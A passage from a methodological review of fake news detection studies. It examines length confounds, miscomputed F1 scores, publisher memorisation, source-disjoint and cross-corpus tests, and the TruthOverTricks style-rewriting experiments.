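To measure how much length contributed to the score within Ax-to-Grind, Haroon cut every item to its first 50 words and trained the model again. F1 fell from 0.929 to 0.922. The difference is about 14 of the 2,017 test items, which could be due to chance.

The result doesn't show that length hardly matters, because the 50-word cap leaves much of the length cue in place. Real items average 35 words, so most are probably under 50 and remain unchanged, while fakes longer than 50 words are all cut to exactly 50. An invented example with 100 items in each class shows the problem.

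| Words | Real | Fake | Kept in each class after length matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 26 | 45 | 20 | 20 |
| 26 to 49 | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 to 100 | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| Over 100 | 5 | 30 | 5 |

The rule "50 words or more means fake" correctly classifies 80 real items and 55 fake ones, an accuracy of 67.5%. Capping every item at 50 words shortens nearly all the items in the bottom two rows, but the rule still classifies every item the same way, because a cap removes only the length differences among texts longer than the cap. It is therefore unclear whether length causes the score within Ax-to-Grind.

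One way to test whether length explains the score is to make all the texts equally long, for example by keeping only the first 20 words of each item and discarding items with fewer. Length would then carry no information. If the score stayed near 0.92, length would not be the explanation. A drop would be harder to interpret, because the score might fall just from the model having less text to read.

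Matching real and fake items by length, as described for headlines, avoids this difficulty because it keeps the texts whole. In the invented example, 65 items remain in each class, and the 50-word rule is right for half of them, no better than guessing. The matched model should be compared with one trained on an unmatched sample of the same size, since a smaller training set also lowers scores. The unmatched model's advantage on its own test set is then roughly the contribution of length. However, matching would favour the shorter fakes, many of which may be captions.

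The next step is to test the matched model on Notri-Fact. If it still labels nearly everything fake, something other than length caused the collapse. A simpler test, which needs no retraining, is to give Haroon's existing model only the first 35 words of each Notri-Fact article. If the verdicts stayed "fake", the length explanation would be doubtful. If many of them changed to "real", length and headline grammar would both remain possible explanations, since the first 35 words include the headline.

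Haroon recommends that dataset builders publish the average article length of each class. Without these averages, new results are hard to judge. For example, Heriot-Watt University's *New AI could stop fake news in Urdu* reports 96% accuracy on a new corpus of 14,178 Urdu articles, 8,283 of them real, but gives no article lengths.

### Recomputing the scores

Haroon names macro F1 as the main measure and prints 0.005 for the transfer from Ax-to-Grind to Notri-Fact, next to an accuracy of 0.501. The two numbers are incompatible. Let A be the accuracy, and let d be the share of all test items correctly labelled fake minus the share correctly labelled real. With two classes,

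macro F1 = (A − d²) / (1 − d²).

Macro F1 is lowest when all the correct verdicts belong to one class. Then d equals A or −A, and the formula gives A / (1 + A). An accuracy of 0.501 therefore means a macro F1 between 0.334 and 0.501, and a macro F1 of 0.005 would require an accuracy of about 0.005.

A model that always predicts "fake" on balanced classes has an F1 of 0.667 for the fake class and 0 for the real class, so its macro F1 is 0.333. Hoy and Koulouri (2022), in *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, report this pattern for one of their support vector machines, with accuracy 0.50, precision 0.25, recall 0.50 and F1 0.33. Haroon's accuracy, precision and recall are nearly the same, and only the F1 differs.

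The 0.005 is probably the F1 of the real class alone. That would be its value if 17 of the 38 articles that the model labelled real were real, since 2 × 17 / (38 + 6,677) = 0.005. The counts of predicted labels still show the collapse, but the correct macro F1 is between 0.33 and 0.34. Haroon takes the near-zero score as evidence that the model had learned a single rule unrelated to meaning. The counts do show that the model gave nearly the same answer every time, but they don't show whether it based that answer on length, headline grammar or something else.

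### Transfer between WELFake and ISOT

For the English test, Haroon trained XLM-RoBERTa separately on WELFake and ISOT. It scored 0.986 within WELFake and 1.000 within ISOT, but did much worse when trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Printed accuracy | Printed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WELFake | ISOT | 0.500 | 0.006 |
| ISOT | WELFake | 0.501 | 0.251 |

Haroon suggests that WELFake's difference in average length, 893 words against 679, contributed to these failures. But the model reads only the first 256 tokens of a text, about 175 words in WELFake, so articles of either average length fill the input. Length could help only with shorter articles, and the shortest are nearly evenly divided between real and fake. Shehnaj and Razzaq (2026), in *Input-Length Effects on Transformer-based Misinformation Detection*, counted 5,736 real and 5,868 fake WELFake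 articles with at most 145 tokens.

Their counts also suggest that WELFake's real articles tend to be longer than its fake ones. About 59% of the real articles have more than 387 tokens, compared with 50% of the fake ones. This contradicts Haroon's averages unless Haroon's label key is reversed, as the Reuters reports in the file also suggest.

Length doesn't explain the results from ISOT to WELFake any better. ISOT's classes are nearly equal in length, like Notri-Fact's, so if equal lengths were enough, a model trained on ISOT should have learned something that transfers. Haroon's other explanation, that the model learned to recognise Reuters, fits the evidence from Verma's audit much better.

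The printed scores are also inconsistent here, since neither 0.006 nor 0.251 can be a macro F1 when accuracy is about 0.50. A reversed label key in one corpus can't have caused the 0.50 accuracy, because it would push a good classifier's accuracy towards zero.

The table has two possible readings. If the accuracies are right and the F1 values describe only one class, as in the Urdu test, the models did no better than guessing. If instead the F1 values are right and the accuracies are wrong, a macro F1 of 0.006 would mean that the model trained on WELFake classified about 0.6% of ISOT correctly, so it separated the classes almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. This would be expected if WELFake contains ISOT and the label key is reversed, because the model would have seen most of the test articles in training.

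Haroon writes that the model trained on WELFake predicted nearly all ISOT articles as one class, which favours the first reading. But 55% of the articles in the cleaned WELFake corpus have label 0, so a constant guess there would score 0.551 or 0.449, not the reported 0.501. The paper gives the number of articles predicted as each class for the Urdu transfer but not for the English ones. The English counts would probably settle the question, and without them the English results are poor evidence about length.

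### Scores by length band

Shehnaj and Razzaq studied input length. They merged WELFake, LIAR, FNC-1 (the Fake News Challenge data) and a collection about the 2024 US elections, then sorted the texts into three bands by number of tokens and tested five transformers on each band. BERT and its close relative RoBERTa can process at most 512 tokens, so longer texts are cut to their first and last 256. Longformer and BigBird can process up to 4,096. LLaMA 2-7B is a small generative language model, adapted here for classification. The table shows macro F1.

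| Model | Up to 145 tokens | 146 to 387 | Over 387 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.840 | 0.958 | 0.983 |
| BERT | 0.838 | 0.948 | 0.975 |
| Longformer | 0.411 | not available | 0.979 |
| BigBird | 0.850 | 0.952 | 0.841 |
| LLaMA 2-7B | 0.697 | 0.474 | 0.490 |
| Median | 0.838 | 0.948 | 0.975 |

The paper describes a strong, steady improvement with length, and the medians do rise steadily, but among the individual models only RoBERTa and BERT improve from each length band to the next. BigBird does worst on the longest texts, and LLaMA scores about as well as guessing on all but the shortest.

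The bands also contain different datasets. LIAR's one-sentence statements make up 22% of the shortest band and practically none of the other two, while WELFake makes up 20% of the shortest band and 67% of the longest. LIAR is hard to classify at any length, and Dell'Oglio and colleagues got an F1 of 0.61 from BERT on an extended version of it. If a model scored 0.61 on LIAR and 0.975 on everything else, whatever the length, it would score about 0.89 in the shortest band and 0.975 in the longest. The mix of datasets could therefore explain 8 of the 14 points between the medians.

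The FNC-1 competition was about whether an article's body agrees with a headline, not whether the article is true. Shehnaj and Razzaq count 36,545 FNC-1 items as real, the same as the number of pairs in the competition's training data whose headline and body are unrelated. If these are the same items, their labels don't show whether the articles are true. FNC-1 makes up 45% of the middle length band and 31% of the longest.

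The paper also describes its training inconsistently. It reports a balanced pool with 78,845 fake items, although the four datasets together have only 73,588. In one place it says that each model was trained once on texts of all lengths, and in another that there were 20 trained models, one for each combination of model and length category (the three bands and a mixed set).

Other comparisons also mix length with dataset, and they reach opposite conclusions. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) found that accuracy rose with average article length across three English datasets (18, 644 and 765 words), and concluded that longer articles give a model more information. Ali and colleagues found higher scores on two collections of Urdu headlines than on two of full articles, and suggested that headlines are denser in information. But in the collection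 with their lowest scores, professional journalists had written the fakes in a journalistic tone, which probably made them harder to detect at any length. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or style.

Shehnaj and Razzaq's study tested two models on the same long texts. RoBERTa, given at most 512 tokens, scored 0.983, and Longformer, given up to eight times as many, scored 0.979. Whatever makes the long articles easy to classify must therefore be in their first and last few hundred words.

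Shehnaj and Razzaq also identified the words most typical of each class in each length band. In the middle band, the strongest signs of a real article were "factbox" (a Reuters heading) and two strings that look like reporters' account names. In the shortest band, the signs of a fake article included "pravda" and "gorafi", both names of publications. Shehnaj and Razzaq deliberately kept web addresses in the text, and they warn that such markers may not work for other sources. For practical use, they recommend either removing the addresses or testing the model on outlets absent from its training data.

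## Testing on publishers and corpora the model has not seen

Testing a model on outlets absent from its training data, as Shehnaj and Razzaq recommend, requires a dataset that records who published each article. WELFake and ISOT don't, but NELA-GT-2018, the large collection labelled by publisher, does. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues used it in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) to measure how much of a classifier's score comes from recognising publishers. Few researchers had run such tests. For *Misinformation vs. Situational Awareness* (2021), a survey of detection methods that work across topics, languages or sources, Xarhoulacos, Anagnostopoulou and colleagues screened 627 documents and kept 16.

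### How a model memorises publishers

Zhou and colleagues labelled every article with its outlet's rating, reliable or unreliable, and drew a sample with equal numbers of each. They trained logistic regression on headlines alone, and the transformer RoBERTa both on headlines alone and on headlines with article bodies.

They began with the usual random split, then made a source-disjoint split by randomly assigning whole websites to training, validation or testing. They repeated this with five different divisions of the sites. The table shows validation accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the five divisions in brackets. Guessing gives 50%.

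| Model and input | Random split | Source-disjoint split | Random split, shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, headline | 77.45 | 67.18 (4.13) | 66.29 |
| RoBERTa, headline | 85.22 | 70.40 (4.28) | 74.37 |
| RoBERTa, headline and body | 96.94 | 80.36 (11.91) | 95.04 |

Every model lost more than 10 points on unfamiliar sites, and the model that scored highest on the random split lost the most, 16.6 points. Its results ranged from below 60% on one division of the sites to over 90% on another. The average of five such results has a standard error of about 5 points, so the size of the loss is uncertain, although it is about three times the standard error.

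The last column comes from an experiment on memorisation. Zhou and colleagues returned to the random split and shuffled the reliability ratings among the sites, so a respected newspaper might be labelled unreliable and a conspiracy site reliable. All the articles from one site still had the same label. A model could therefore do well only by working out from the text which site an article came from and recalling that site's label. RoBERTa with headline and body reached 95.04%, less than two points below its score with the true ratings.

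The experiment shows that the model can memorise such a table. It does not prove that the model does so when the true ratings are available, but the lower scores on unfamiliar sites suggest that it mostly does. Headlines alone identify a site less well, and both headline models did about 11 points better with the true ratings than with shuffled ones. Reliable sites' headlines must therefore have something in common beyond each site's own habits. Some of this carries over to new sites, where the headline models still scored 17 and 20 points above guessing. The shared features could reflect genre, such as the difference between newspaper and blog headlines, as much as reliability.

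Moderators need a text classifier for sites that nobody has rated yet, and the source-disjoint split imitates that situation. The random split might be enough for a moderator who deals only with known publishers, but Zhou and colleagues argue that a list of blocked sites handles those publishers without a classifier.

They also labelled each unfamiliar site by a vote over the predictions for its articles. RoBERTa classified 88% of the sites correctly from headlines and 85% from full articles, compared with 69% for always choosing the more common kind of site. Voting worked worse for sites with fewer than 100 articles, and many new sites start out that small. Even some sites with over 1,000 articles were misclassified.

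### Which new sites are easy

The wide variation between divisions might arise because some test sites resemble training sites. To check this, Zhou and colleagues represented each site by the average of RoBERTa's internal representations of its articles. For each test site, they divided the distance to the nearest training site with the opposite label by the distance to the nearest one with the same label. A high ratio means the test site is much closer to a training site with its own label than to any with the opposite label.

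The ten sites that RoBERTa classified best had an average ratio of 11.59, and the ten it classified worst had 5.79. Three other distance measures gave the same ordering. The ratio for the worst sites is puzzling, because a site almost six times closer to its own class should be easy to classify. A few extreme values may dominate the averages. The comparison still supports the view that a model's success on a new site depends largely on whether the training data contains a similar one, which would make new kinds of unreliable site harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues tried training a model to reduce these distances, but it did not do significantly better.

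Time mattered less, as models trained on articles from 2018 showed no clear decline over the twelve months of 2019, and Verma's date split on ISOT also made no difference. The articles from unfamiliar sites that RoBERTa classified correctly were often about sport, and those it misclassified were often about politics, the subject for which people most want such a classifier.

### Advice for building datasets

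Zhou and colleagues advise collecting articles directly from many outlets, using article-level labels where possible, and publishing ready-made splits in which neither sources nor dates overlap. Time had no effect in their own tests, but they recommend separate dates because stronger models might memorise events. They also advise researchers who use a dataset to report results on sites with few articles and on other corpora.

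As a quick check before training a large model, Zhou and colleagues also recommend training a simple word-counting classifier and inspecting its strongest words. On FakeNewsNet, a collection based on fact-checks that includes the GossipCop stories, logistic regression on headlines reached about 78%, while BERT with headline and body reached only 81%. The words that pointed most strongly to "unreliable" included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", because the fact-checkers had mostly examined celebrity gossip. FakeNewsNet is about three quarters real, so unless they balanced it, a classifier that always answered "reliable" would have scored about 75%. On Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, word counts (86.91%) did slightly better than the published BERT results (86.44%).

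A large gap between a simple and a complex model does not prove that a dataset is sound, though a small gap is a warning sign. On NELA's headlines, RoBERTa beat logistic regression by almost 8 points, and adding the body text gave it another 12. The data would have looked demanding by this check, but RoBERTa's advantage came largely from recognising sites better.

### How the choice of test reorders classifiers

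Researchers also use the random split to decide which of several classifiers is best. Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, examined whether the ranking depends on the test used. They contacted the researchers behind 17 published classifiers and obtained five usable ones.

| Classifier | What it uses |
|---|---|
| RDEL | word and word-pair counts, and the similarity of headline and body |
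| BTC | stylistic features and word embeddings |
| NELA | over 100 features of style, emotion and complexity |
| CSI | the text and timing of tweets about an article, and who posted them |
| HOAX | which users shared an article |

The NELA classifier is separate from the NELA dataset. Bozarth and Budak ran the three text classifiers on 304,100 articles from NELA-GT-2018, and all five classifiers on 231,600 articles that people had shared in tweets about Trump or Clinton around the 2016 election. The labels came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, and roughly one article in seven was labelled fake. They tested each classifier on a random split, on later dates and on unseen domains. For the unseen domains, they trained on 90% of the websites and tested on the rest, ten times.

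On the NELA articles, RDEL's ROC-AUC was 0.97 on the random split and 0.72 on unseen domains. BTC's score fell similarly. Bozarth and Budak had already deleted 4,100 names of news sites from the text, so removing names does not stop a model from recognising publishers. They suggest that small habits are enough, such as the New York Times's practice of calling the president "Mr." However, each round tested the models on only 13 of the 130 websites, about four of them fake.

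The NELA classifier's score fell less, from 0.80 to 0.73 on the election articles. Bozarth and Budak think general stylistic features may be less tied to individual sites than words are. RDEL and BTC also did worse on later dates, unlike the models in Zhou and colleagues' test. The effect of time therefore seems to depend on the classifier and the data.

On a random split, BTC's ROC-AUC also differed by dataset, at 0.96 on the NELA articles and 0.78 on the election articles. Bozarth and Budak attribute the gap to topic, since almost all the election articles are about the two candidates and so resemble each other more. The number of articles per site could also explain it. The median site has about 1,120 articles in the NELA data and 13 in the election data, so a classifier has far less chance to learn a site's habits from the election data.

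The choice of measure also changed the ranking. On unseen domains in the election data, CSI ranked second by ROC-AUC and fourth by F1. It had the highest precision of the five models and the lowest recall. Low recall at the chosen cutoff reduces F1 but not ROC-AUC, which does not depend on a single cutoff. A hypothetical test set of 1,000 articles, 140 of them fake, shows why the choice of measure matters.

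| | Fakes caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious classifier | 56 | 14 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Eager classifier | 112 | 140 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The classifier that flags articles more readily has the higher F1 score, but it wrongly flags ten times as many genuine articles. Bozarth and Budak would prefer a classifier that flags less readily for barring websites from advertising services, where a false positive costs a publisher money. One that flags more readily suits researchers who want a long list of suspicious sites to check by hand.

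Bozarth and Budak also compared which credible sites the classifiers wrongly flagged on unseen domains. All five classifiers flagged credible conservative-leaning sites more often than credible liberal-leaning ones, and all except HOAX flagged small sites more often than large ones. HOAX had the best F1, 0.42, but its false-alarm rate was 40 percentage points higher for conservative sites than for liberal ones. The NELA classifier had an F1 of 0.39 and a difference of only 10 points. One possible reason is that the training data has few liberal-leaning fake sites, so a conservative tone predicts the label "fake", which would be a shortcut like the ones based on house style. Another possible reason, which Bozarth and Budak take from other research, is that some right-leaning mainstream outlets repeated false claims, in which case the error is in the publisher-level labels.

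### Training on one corpus and testing on another

A cross-corpus test also changes the method of collecting and labelling articles, which a source-disjoint split keeps the same. Kishi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on four corpora and tested each model on several. The training corpora were ISOT, FakeNewsNet, the "reliable or unreliable" collection from a Kaggle competition, which is also part of WELFake, and the 2019 edition of NELA. For NELA, they excluded outlets with mixed or missing ratings, which left 571,654 articles. They used the 2020 edition only for testing. The table gives macro F1.

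| Trained on | Kaggle | FakeNewsNet | ISOT | NELA 2019 | NELA 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 | – | – |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 | – | – |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 | – | – |
| NELA 2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 | 0.787 | 0.613 |

The model trained on ISOT scored almost perfectly on ISOT and worst on both other corpora. Kishi and colleagues conclude that it had learned to tell sources apart, and that ISOT is unsuitable for testing generalisation. The accuracies support this. On Kaggle, the model's accuracy was 0.548 and its macro F1 was 0.354. A classifier that gave every article the same label and had that accuracy would have the same macro F1 (0.548 / 1.548 = 0.354), so the model must have given almost every Kaggle article the same label. On FakeNewsNet its accuracy was 0.285, not far above the 0.25 it would get by calling everything fake.

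Scores in the same row are hard to compare because the test sets contain different shares of fake articles. A classifier that calls everything fake gets a macro F1 of 0.33 on a balanced test set but 0.20 on FakeNewsNet, where only a quarter of the articles are fake. The gap between 0.354 and 0.224 therefore doesn't show that ISOT's rule fits gossip worse than politics. Comparisons within a column are safer because the test articles and their labels stay the same.

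### Why many publishers helped

Within each column, the model trained on NELA 2019 beat every other model tested on a corpus it wasn't trained on, probably because NELA 2019 has 261 sources. With many outlets on each side, a model can't separate reliable from unreliable news by a single house style, as it can with that of Reuters in ISOT. Patterns that many reliable outlets share are more useful in training than the habits of one outlet, and they are also more likely to hold for outlets outside the training data.

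Kishi and colleagues then added the NELA articles, with their publisher-level labels, to the training data of the smaller corpora. Scores on other corpora rose by 27 points on average, and scores on the model's own corpus fell by 0.7 points. For the model trained on ISOT, macro F1 rose from 0.354 to 0.704 on Kaggle and from 0.224 to 0.589 on FakeNewsNet. Yet in five of the six cross-corpus pairs, the model did better when trained on NELA alone than on NELA combined with a smaller corpus, even though Kishi and colleagues regard the smaller corpora as having the better labels.

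More text alone did not help. Another experiment used the NELA articles without their labels, through virtual adversarial training. This method makes tiny changes to the numbers that represent an article, chosen to alter the verdict as much as possible, and trains the model to keep its verdict the same. Scores on other corpora changed little in most cases, and the Kaggle-trained model's score on ISOT fell from 0.816 to 0.616. The method makes verdicts more stable, but it doesn't correct a wrong rule the model has already learned.

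The 0.961 on ISOT should be read with some caution because Kishi and colleagues did not remove any publishers shared with NELA. All of ISOT's real articles come from Reuters, so if NELA's reliable sources include Reuters or outlets that reprint its reports, the model had already been trained on that publisher's reports. Some of ISOT's fake sites may be in NELA too. The test is therefore cross-corpus but perhaps not source-disjoint.

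### What publisher-level labels cannot teach

Publisher-level labels don't train a model to distinguish a site's true stories from its false ones, however many outlets it learns from. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a Daily Mail report that the former Senate candidate Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The report is accurate and much like the BBC's coverage on the same day, but it is labelled "unreliable" because the Daily Mail has a low rating, so a model that classified it as true would be marked wrong.

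Training on publisher-level labels can at best produce a good estimate of whether a text comes from an unreliable outlet. Suppose that 60% of the articles from unreliable outlets contain a falsehood and 5% of those from reliable outlets do. With equal numbers of each, a model that identified the type of outlet perfectly would score 100% on publisher-level labels. If the same predictions were used to classify articles as true or false, 77.5% of them would be correct. The model would also classify every article from a given outlet the same way, so an editor could not use it to choose which of the day's stories to check.

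### The Kaggle score of 0.631

BERT trained and tested on Kaggle scored only 0.631, which is surprisingly low for a random-looking split of one collection. Kishi and colleagues say the competition's predefined split probably reduced leakage and gave a more realistic score, but the evidence is against this explanation.

Kaggle never released the labels for the competition's test file, and scored competitors' predictions against them itself. The competition's data description, repeated in the GitHub repository *fake news*, states that the test file has the same columns as the training file except the label. One competitor, mrmorgan17, reports in *FakeNews* accuracies of 0.990 and 0.986 on the two parts of the hidden labels, using TF-IDF features and boosted decision trees. If a word-counting method gets about 99% on the predefined split, the split cannot explain BERT's 63%. The Kaggle-trained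 BERT even did better on ISOT (0.816) than on its own test set.

Kishi and colleagues count 25,993 labelled Kaggle articles, all 20,800 from the training file plus 5,193 from the test file. They don't explain where they got the labels for the test articles. Kaggle competitions usually include a sample submission, a file that shows competitors the required format and whose labels need not be right. Treating those labels as correct would produce this kind of result, though this explanation is a conjecture.

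The errors in such a key could not be purely random. If they were, about 36% of the labels would have to be wrong for a model that was 98% correct to score 0.632, and no model could score much above 0.64. But BERT trained on both ISOT and NELA reached an accuracy of 0.708 on the same articles. Both scores would be possible if a weak classifier had filled in the sample file, because other models might share its mistakes.

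Until somebody checks the answer key for the Kaggle test file, the Kaggle column of the table is poor evidence about generalisation. It still shows that the ISOT-trained model gives every article the same verdict, which is visible whatever the key contains. The Kaggle-trained model's scores on ISOT and FakeNewsNet are also unaffected, because they don't depend on that file.

### Language models without training on the task

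Kishi and colleagues also had two general language models classify the articles zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task. The models are listed as LLaMA3.1-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. The first is presumably the 8-billion-parameter model, the smallest Llama 3.1 from Meta. The second is an open-weight model from OpenAI. Both are small next to the leading models of 2026. The table gives macro F1, with BERT trained on NELA alone for comparison.

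| Model | Kaggle | FakeNewsNet | ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-7B | 0.667 | 0.604 | 0.851 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.439 | 0.360 | 0.642 |
| BERT trained on NELA 2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |

LLaMA matched the NELA-trained model except on ISOT. It also beat the models trained on any single smaller corpus when those models were tested on a different corpus. GPT-OSS-20B labelled too many articles as fake. At most 1.1% of answers were unusable, too few to explain its low scores.

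A zero-shot model cannot learn a dataset's artefacts from its labels, but it can still use an article's source as a cue. Kishi and colleagues mention removing only line breaks and stray symbols when they cleaned the text, so the name "Reuters" probably remained at the start of most real ISOT articles, and a language model has learned that Reuters is a respected agency. Deleting the name and running the test again would show how much of the 0.851 depends on it. A language model may also have learned about the events of 2016 and 2017, but that would not help it classify future news.

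None of the models from outside FakeNewsNet, including LLaMA, reached 0.75 accuracy on it, which a classifier would get by labelling every article real. Macro F1 does not show this because it weights the rare fake class and the common real class equally.

### What else can lower a score

As Dell'Oglio and colleagues pointed out, changing the dataset usually changes several things at once, so a lower score does not prove that the classifier relied on a shortcut. The other tests change fewer things.

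| Test | Publishers | Topic | Meaning of "fake" | Class prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-disjoint split of one dataset | new | may change with the publishers | same | same if the researcher balances it |
| Later articles from the same outlets | same | follows the news | same | may change |
| Cross-corpus test | usually new, but may overlap | usually changes | usually changes | usually changes |

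The corpora in Kishi and colleagues' matrix differ most visibly in topic. A topic classifier labelled most articles in Kaggle, ISOT and NELA as politics and most in FakeNewsNet as entertainment. A model trained on political news could therefore do badly on FakeNewsNet even if it had learned something real about political falsehoods. The same problem affects Verma's topic-disjoint split and transfer to LIAR. A source-disjoint split within a single topic would reduce it.

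Corpora also define "fake" differently. FakeNewsNet uses fact-checkers' verdicts on single stories, while NELA uses ratings of outlets. Lists of outlets also disagree. Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020), in *Higher Ground?*, compared five lists of fake news sites and three of mainstream ones. They found that the measured amount of fake news about the 2016 presidential nominees varied significantly with the choice of list, though trends over time were more stable. If two corpora would label 15% of the same articles differently, a model that had learned the first corpus's definition perfectly, without using any shortcut, would still score only 85% on the second.

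Macro F1 fell from 0.787 on NELA 2019 to 0.613 on NELA 2020. Kishi and colleagues attribute the fall to the passage of time or a change in the mix of outlets, but do not mention that fake articles make up 22% of the 2019 corpus and 52% of the 2020 corpus. This difference could change macro F1 even if the model's error rates stayed the same. The 2019 score alone does not determine the size of the change, because several pairs of recall and false-alarm rate would give 0.787, and each implies a different score for 2020.

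| Model with a macro F1 of 0.787 in 2019 | Macro F1 in 2020 |
|---|---|
| catches 47% of fakes, no false alarms | 0.71 |
| catches all fakes, false alarms on 23% of real articles | 0.88 |

The change in the prior could therefore have raised the score, or lowered it by at most about 8 points. The remaining drop of at least 10 points must come from worse error rates. These could reflect new publishers, since the 2020 edition has 519 sources, or new subjects such as the pandemic. Testing the 2019 model separately on outlets that appear in both editions and on outlets new in 2020 would help to distinguish these explanations. This needs no new data because NELA records the source of every article.

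## Changing the wording while keeping the facts: the TruthOverTricks tests

A lower score on new publishers can have several causes. To test the effect of wording alone, a researcher can intervene by rewording a text, keeping its facts the same and running the classifier again. Whether a mayor hid a report on poisoned water doesn't depend on how sensational the headline is, so a detector of falsehood should give the same verdict both times. In Verma's notation, the researcher replaces the style s and keeps the content c, so only s can explain a change of verdict.

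Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, built a set of tests called TruthOverTricks around this idea. They took up to 1,000 items from each of 16 datasets, usually half of them fake. Fourteen are public collections of articles, rumours and tweets, including GossipCop. Wan and colleagues made the other two, NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo, from question-answering data. They turned each question and its answer into a statement, for example that people were last on the moon in December 1972, and had a language model supply a wrong answer for the fake version.

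TruthOverTricks tested seven detectors. Two are language models, Mistral and Llama 3, which received only a prompt asking whether a text was true. Two more, BERT and DeBERTa, are transformers that turn a text into numbers, and a small network trained on the labelled items predicts the label from those numbers. The other three are also trained and use methods meant to keep irrelevant features from affecting the decision.

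### Splits that reverse an existing pattern

The simplest test selects texts instead of rewriting them. Wan and colleagues used programs to sort every text by four properties: sentiment (positive or negative), style (subjective or neutral), topic (two groups of four topics) and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the words are to a language model. They then picked training items that paired a property with the label one way, for instance negative fakes and positive real items, and test items that reversed the pairing. For comparison, they trained the same detector on a random sample of the same size.

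Many of the published accuracy percentages represent only a few items, so the table converts some of DeBERTa's results back into counts.

| Dataset and property | Test items | Correct after random training | Correct after reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pheme, sentiment | 29 | 26 | 9 |
| GossipCop, perplexity | 43 | 34 | 11 |
| Tianchi, topic | 57 | 46 | 20 |
| NQ-Misinfo, style | 92 | 43 | 0 |
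| Kaggle2, sentiment | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| MultiLingual, style | 27 | 17 | 25 |
| Streaming-Misinfo, topic | 45 | 22 | 32 |
| COCO, style | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The 100% improvement that Wan and colleagues list for COCO amounts to a single tweet. They suggest that scores rose because a property may happen to line up with the truth. But a detector that relied on the property should do worse when the pattern is reversed, so chance or a greater tendency to answer "fake" seems a likelier explanation. Because the test sets are so small, they ran each experiment five times and reported the best result. This pushes scores up, and an average would have been more informative.

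Pooling the items from the 14 public datasets gives steadier figures. Reversing the style lowered DeBERTa's accuracy from 87% to 81% on 301 items. For topic it fell from 85% to 73% on 555 items, for sentiment from 85% to 67% on 340 (leaving out one dataset with nine test items), and for perplexity from 83% to 59% on 564. The detectors seem to pick up these properties, although style has the smallest effect.

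The most extreme result, 0% on NQ-Misinfo, probably has little to do with style. More than 90% of that dataset's statements are neutral in style, so if neutral statements mostly have one label in training and the labels are swapped for testing, the most common label changes too. A detector that had learned only which label was more common in training would then get almost every test statement wrong. Streaming-Misinfo has nearly the same problem, and DeBERTa's score there fell from 90 of 92 items to 13.

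The test sets also appear to contain only fake items. The Kaggle1 style test has 63 items, about a fifth of the dataset's 306 neutral fakes, which is the share Wan and colleagues set aside for testing. Mistral, which had no training that could mislead it, got one of the 63 right, compared with 42% on the dataset's ordinary test set. That is hard to explain unless nearly all the items are fake and Mistral usually answers "real". If so, the accuracies measure the share of fakes a detector catches, and anything that makes it answer "real" more often lowers them.

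In Kaggle1, the rule "neutral means fake, subjective means real" classifies 765 of 1,000 items correctly. In Kaggle2 the opposite rule gets 732 right, so a detector that had learned the Kaggle1 rule would score 27% there. Wan and colleagues point out that the two Kaggle collections are exceptions, and that in most of the datasets these properties are distributed similarly among fake and real items.

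### Planting a cue by rewriting

To control the cue directly, Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 rewrite the texts with positive or negative sentiment, a formal or informal tone, simple or complex words, or in the voice of a young or old, male or female author. In a further condition, it made more general changes, paraphrasing a text, making it more convincing or developing it into a news story. Both real and fake items were rewritten, so a classifier could not identify the label from traces of the language model alone.

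When the cue is word choice, for example, the detector trains on fakes in simple words and real items in complex words, then is tested on the reverse. Wan and colleagues also ran the experiment with the training and test pairings swapped, and averaged the two results. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over all 16 datasets. CATCH is one of the three detectors designed to ignore irrelevant features.

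| Planted cue | Llama 3 (prompted) | BERT | DeBERTa | CATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, original texts | 58.8 | 78.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 |
| Type of general rewriting | 54.8 | 17.3 | 11.2 | 16.9 |
| Sentiment | 52.6 | 9.1 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| Tone | 56.4 | 8.8 | 6.7 | 14.9 |
| Word choice | 56.9 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 16.1 |
| Author's age | 53.8 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 73.1 |
| Author's gender | 53.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 74.6 |

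The age and gender rows serve as an unintended control. Human judges could not tell the "young" versions from the "old" ones or the "male" from the "female", so the rewriting had added hardly any cue. The trained detectors lost only about 4 to 6 points there. Rewriting alone therefore does little harm, and the much larger losses in the rows above must come from pairing a visible cue with the label.

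Wan and colleagues ran two more checks on what the detectors had learned. After training DeBERTa on texts with planted sentiment, they tested it on two ordinary sentiment datasets. Its accuracy had risen by up to 26.7%, although it was never given sentiment labels. On AntiVax, a collection of tweets about vaccines, they gradually raised the share of training items that paired cue and label the same way as the test items. Accuracy climbed towards 100%, above the 93% that DeBERTa reached on the original tweets. ISOT is at the high end of this range, because its nearly perfect cue points the same way in training and testing.

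Wan and colleagues planted the cue and made it perfectly reliable in training, so the results show that these detectors will learn to use such a cue when it is available, but not how much they rely on word choice in the original data.

### Why 6% is stronger evidence than 50%

On a balanced two-class test, a detector with no useful information scores about 50%. Many things can cause this, such as unfamiliar vocabulary, garbled text or too little training data. A score of 50% on reworded texts could therefore mean that the detector had relied on a shortcut, or just that it could not handle the new wording.

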